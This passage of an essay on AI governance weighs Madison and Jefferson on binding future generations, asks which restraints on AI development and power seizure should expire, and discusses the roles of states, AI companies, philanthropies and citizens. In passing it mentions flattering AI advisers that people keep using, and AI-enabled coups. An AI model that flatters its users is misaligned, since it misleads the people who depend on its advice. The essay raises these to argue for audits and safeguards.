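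Madison also worried that when laws expired, property rights would lapse, factions would fight over the new terms, and the country might be without a government for a while. Jefferson had argued that letting each generation repeal the laws it disliked was no substitute for an expiry date, because bribery, unequal representation and other obstacles can prevent a majority from repealing them.

Each view seems right about some rules. A delay in AI development should expire, because some people will gain from it and try to prolong it. A ban on seizing power should have no expiry date, because anyone planning to seize power could prepare to act when it lapsed. People should still be able to amend the ban later, through a procedure that no single faction controls.

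Madison argued that a majority has no natural right to bind a minority, so majority rule, which Jefferson had taken for granted, requires that everyone first agree to it. People born later never agreed, and if only express consent could bind them, each new adult would have to approve every law. Madison thought the only way out was to infer consent when people don't object. But silence can count as consent only if people could safely have objected, which is a second reason to protect critics.

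The political theorist Stephen Holmes offered a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). As Kis explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), people can't act together until they settle on a way of making decisions, and they can't decide anything else if that procedure is always open to challenge. People who fix a procedure that their successors can't easily change therefore enable those successors to govern themselves.

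The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that this doesn't really bind anyone, since a procedure doesn't rule out any particular decision. He compared true self-binding to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would take away his judgement. Waldron argued that lawmakers who bind a later majority can't assume it will be less rational than they are, because it may simply disagree with them.

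His objection is even stronger against people who believe in deferral, because they expect later people to be wiser. If they bound those people, they would be like a bewitched Ulysses ordering his future, clear-headed self to stay tied up. The comparison still supports temporary restraints for the next few years, when panic or a race between countries might push leaders into something they would regret. For permanent restraints they need Holmes's much narrower argument, which supports having some means of collective choice, but not today's parliaments in particular.

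Kis argues that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, so even perfectly rational people have reason to commit themselves to the better one. This could justify entrenching much more than Holmes's argument does, including courts that strike down laws. But it requires present people to know which procedures work best, and superhuman advice might well change their minds about that. Dorf (2012), in *The Aspirational Constitution*, reaches much the same conclusion as Holmes's argument. He finds it easy to justify inheriting ground rules for cooperation, such as the terms of office of elected officials, but harder to justify constitutional language that goes further.

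*Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle* (Strauss, 2003) asks why Americans should let people who died long ago rule them, when they would not let even the most extraordinary group of foreigners do so. Later generations could object in the same way to conditions we set now. The narrow conditions are meant to protect their ability to choose without ruling them, just as a neighbour who stops a burglar from taking someone's house doesn't thereby rule the owner. Conditions that made later generations' choices for them would still be open to the objection.

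Early rules may also fail to bind anybody. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could hold a political community to its own constitution as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. Moorhouse agreed, in the discussion thread, that people shouldn't expect binding treaties on space to hold. The weakness of written rules has also protected later generations, who could always ignore a bad constitution if enough of them agreed. AI systems that enforced a constitution exactly as its founders wrote it could make it binding, and Jefferson's question of whether one generation may bind another would then matter far more than it did in 1789. People who secure the narrow conditions should therefore avoid enforcing them with machines that later people can't overrule. A later majority might then abandon a good rule, but it could also escape from a bad one.

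### Who may act

A reader of MacAskill's essay on viatopia objected to the word "we", writing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where humanity should go, "we" would already have had it. The narrow conditions don't require agreement about where to go, but somebody still has to secure them. Amodei wrote in his November post that no single decision-maker does or should determine how much to automate, and that society, governments, companies and individuals would each make some of the choices.

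States can do the most, because they can pass laws, protect critics, pay for public access and sign treaties. They are also the most dangerous, since Torges expects heads of government to be behind most seizures of power. It therefore matters which part of the state acts. In his 1789 letter Jefferson praised the new American constitution for moving the power to start wars from the executive to the legislature, "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay". By the same reasoning, legislatures would control how far an army may automate its chain of command. Treaties would reduce the advantage a government gains by refusing to limit itself, but only among the countries that sign.

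AI companies can act fastest, and some of the narrow conditions depend on them. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to refuse to help with a coup or to let auditors examine its models, because it is limiting itself. It has a much weaker claim to decide things for everyone else. The newsletter Obsolete gives the analogy of an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was only open to the idea that governments should have a say in its use. Obsolete accepts that individuals might hand particular decisions to machines, but distinguishes this from a few technologists permanently making that choice for everyone.

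In a February interview that Obsolete quotes, Amodei said that representative governments might have some input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. That complaint is fair, but slowness is a better reason to start early than to wait, because legislatures will fall even further behind if AI speeds up and they don't.

Philanthropies can fund work that companies and governments have little reason to fund, such as independent audits and trials of new ways to deliberate. They have no authority over anyone, which makes them fairly safe, but they answer only to their donors. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to help American election offices cope with the pandemic. Many Republicans saw it as an attempt to influence the result, and more than 20 states have since banned or restricted private funding of election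 offices. A foundation that paid for a public AI adviser would face the same suspicion even if the adviser were excellent. It would probably do better to fund several rival auditors and let them publish whatever they find.

Citizens have the best claim to decide for a whole society but find it hardest to act together. They also act differently as customers and as voters. Someone who enjoys a flattering AI adviser may keep using it and still vote for a law requiring auditors to test it. Markets alone are therefore unlikely to provide honest advisers, even if most people would support them as voters. Citizens can also refuse to cooperate, which no company or foundation can do for them. Soldiers, officials and engineers can still decline to build or operate the systems that would replace them, but only while their employers need them.
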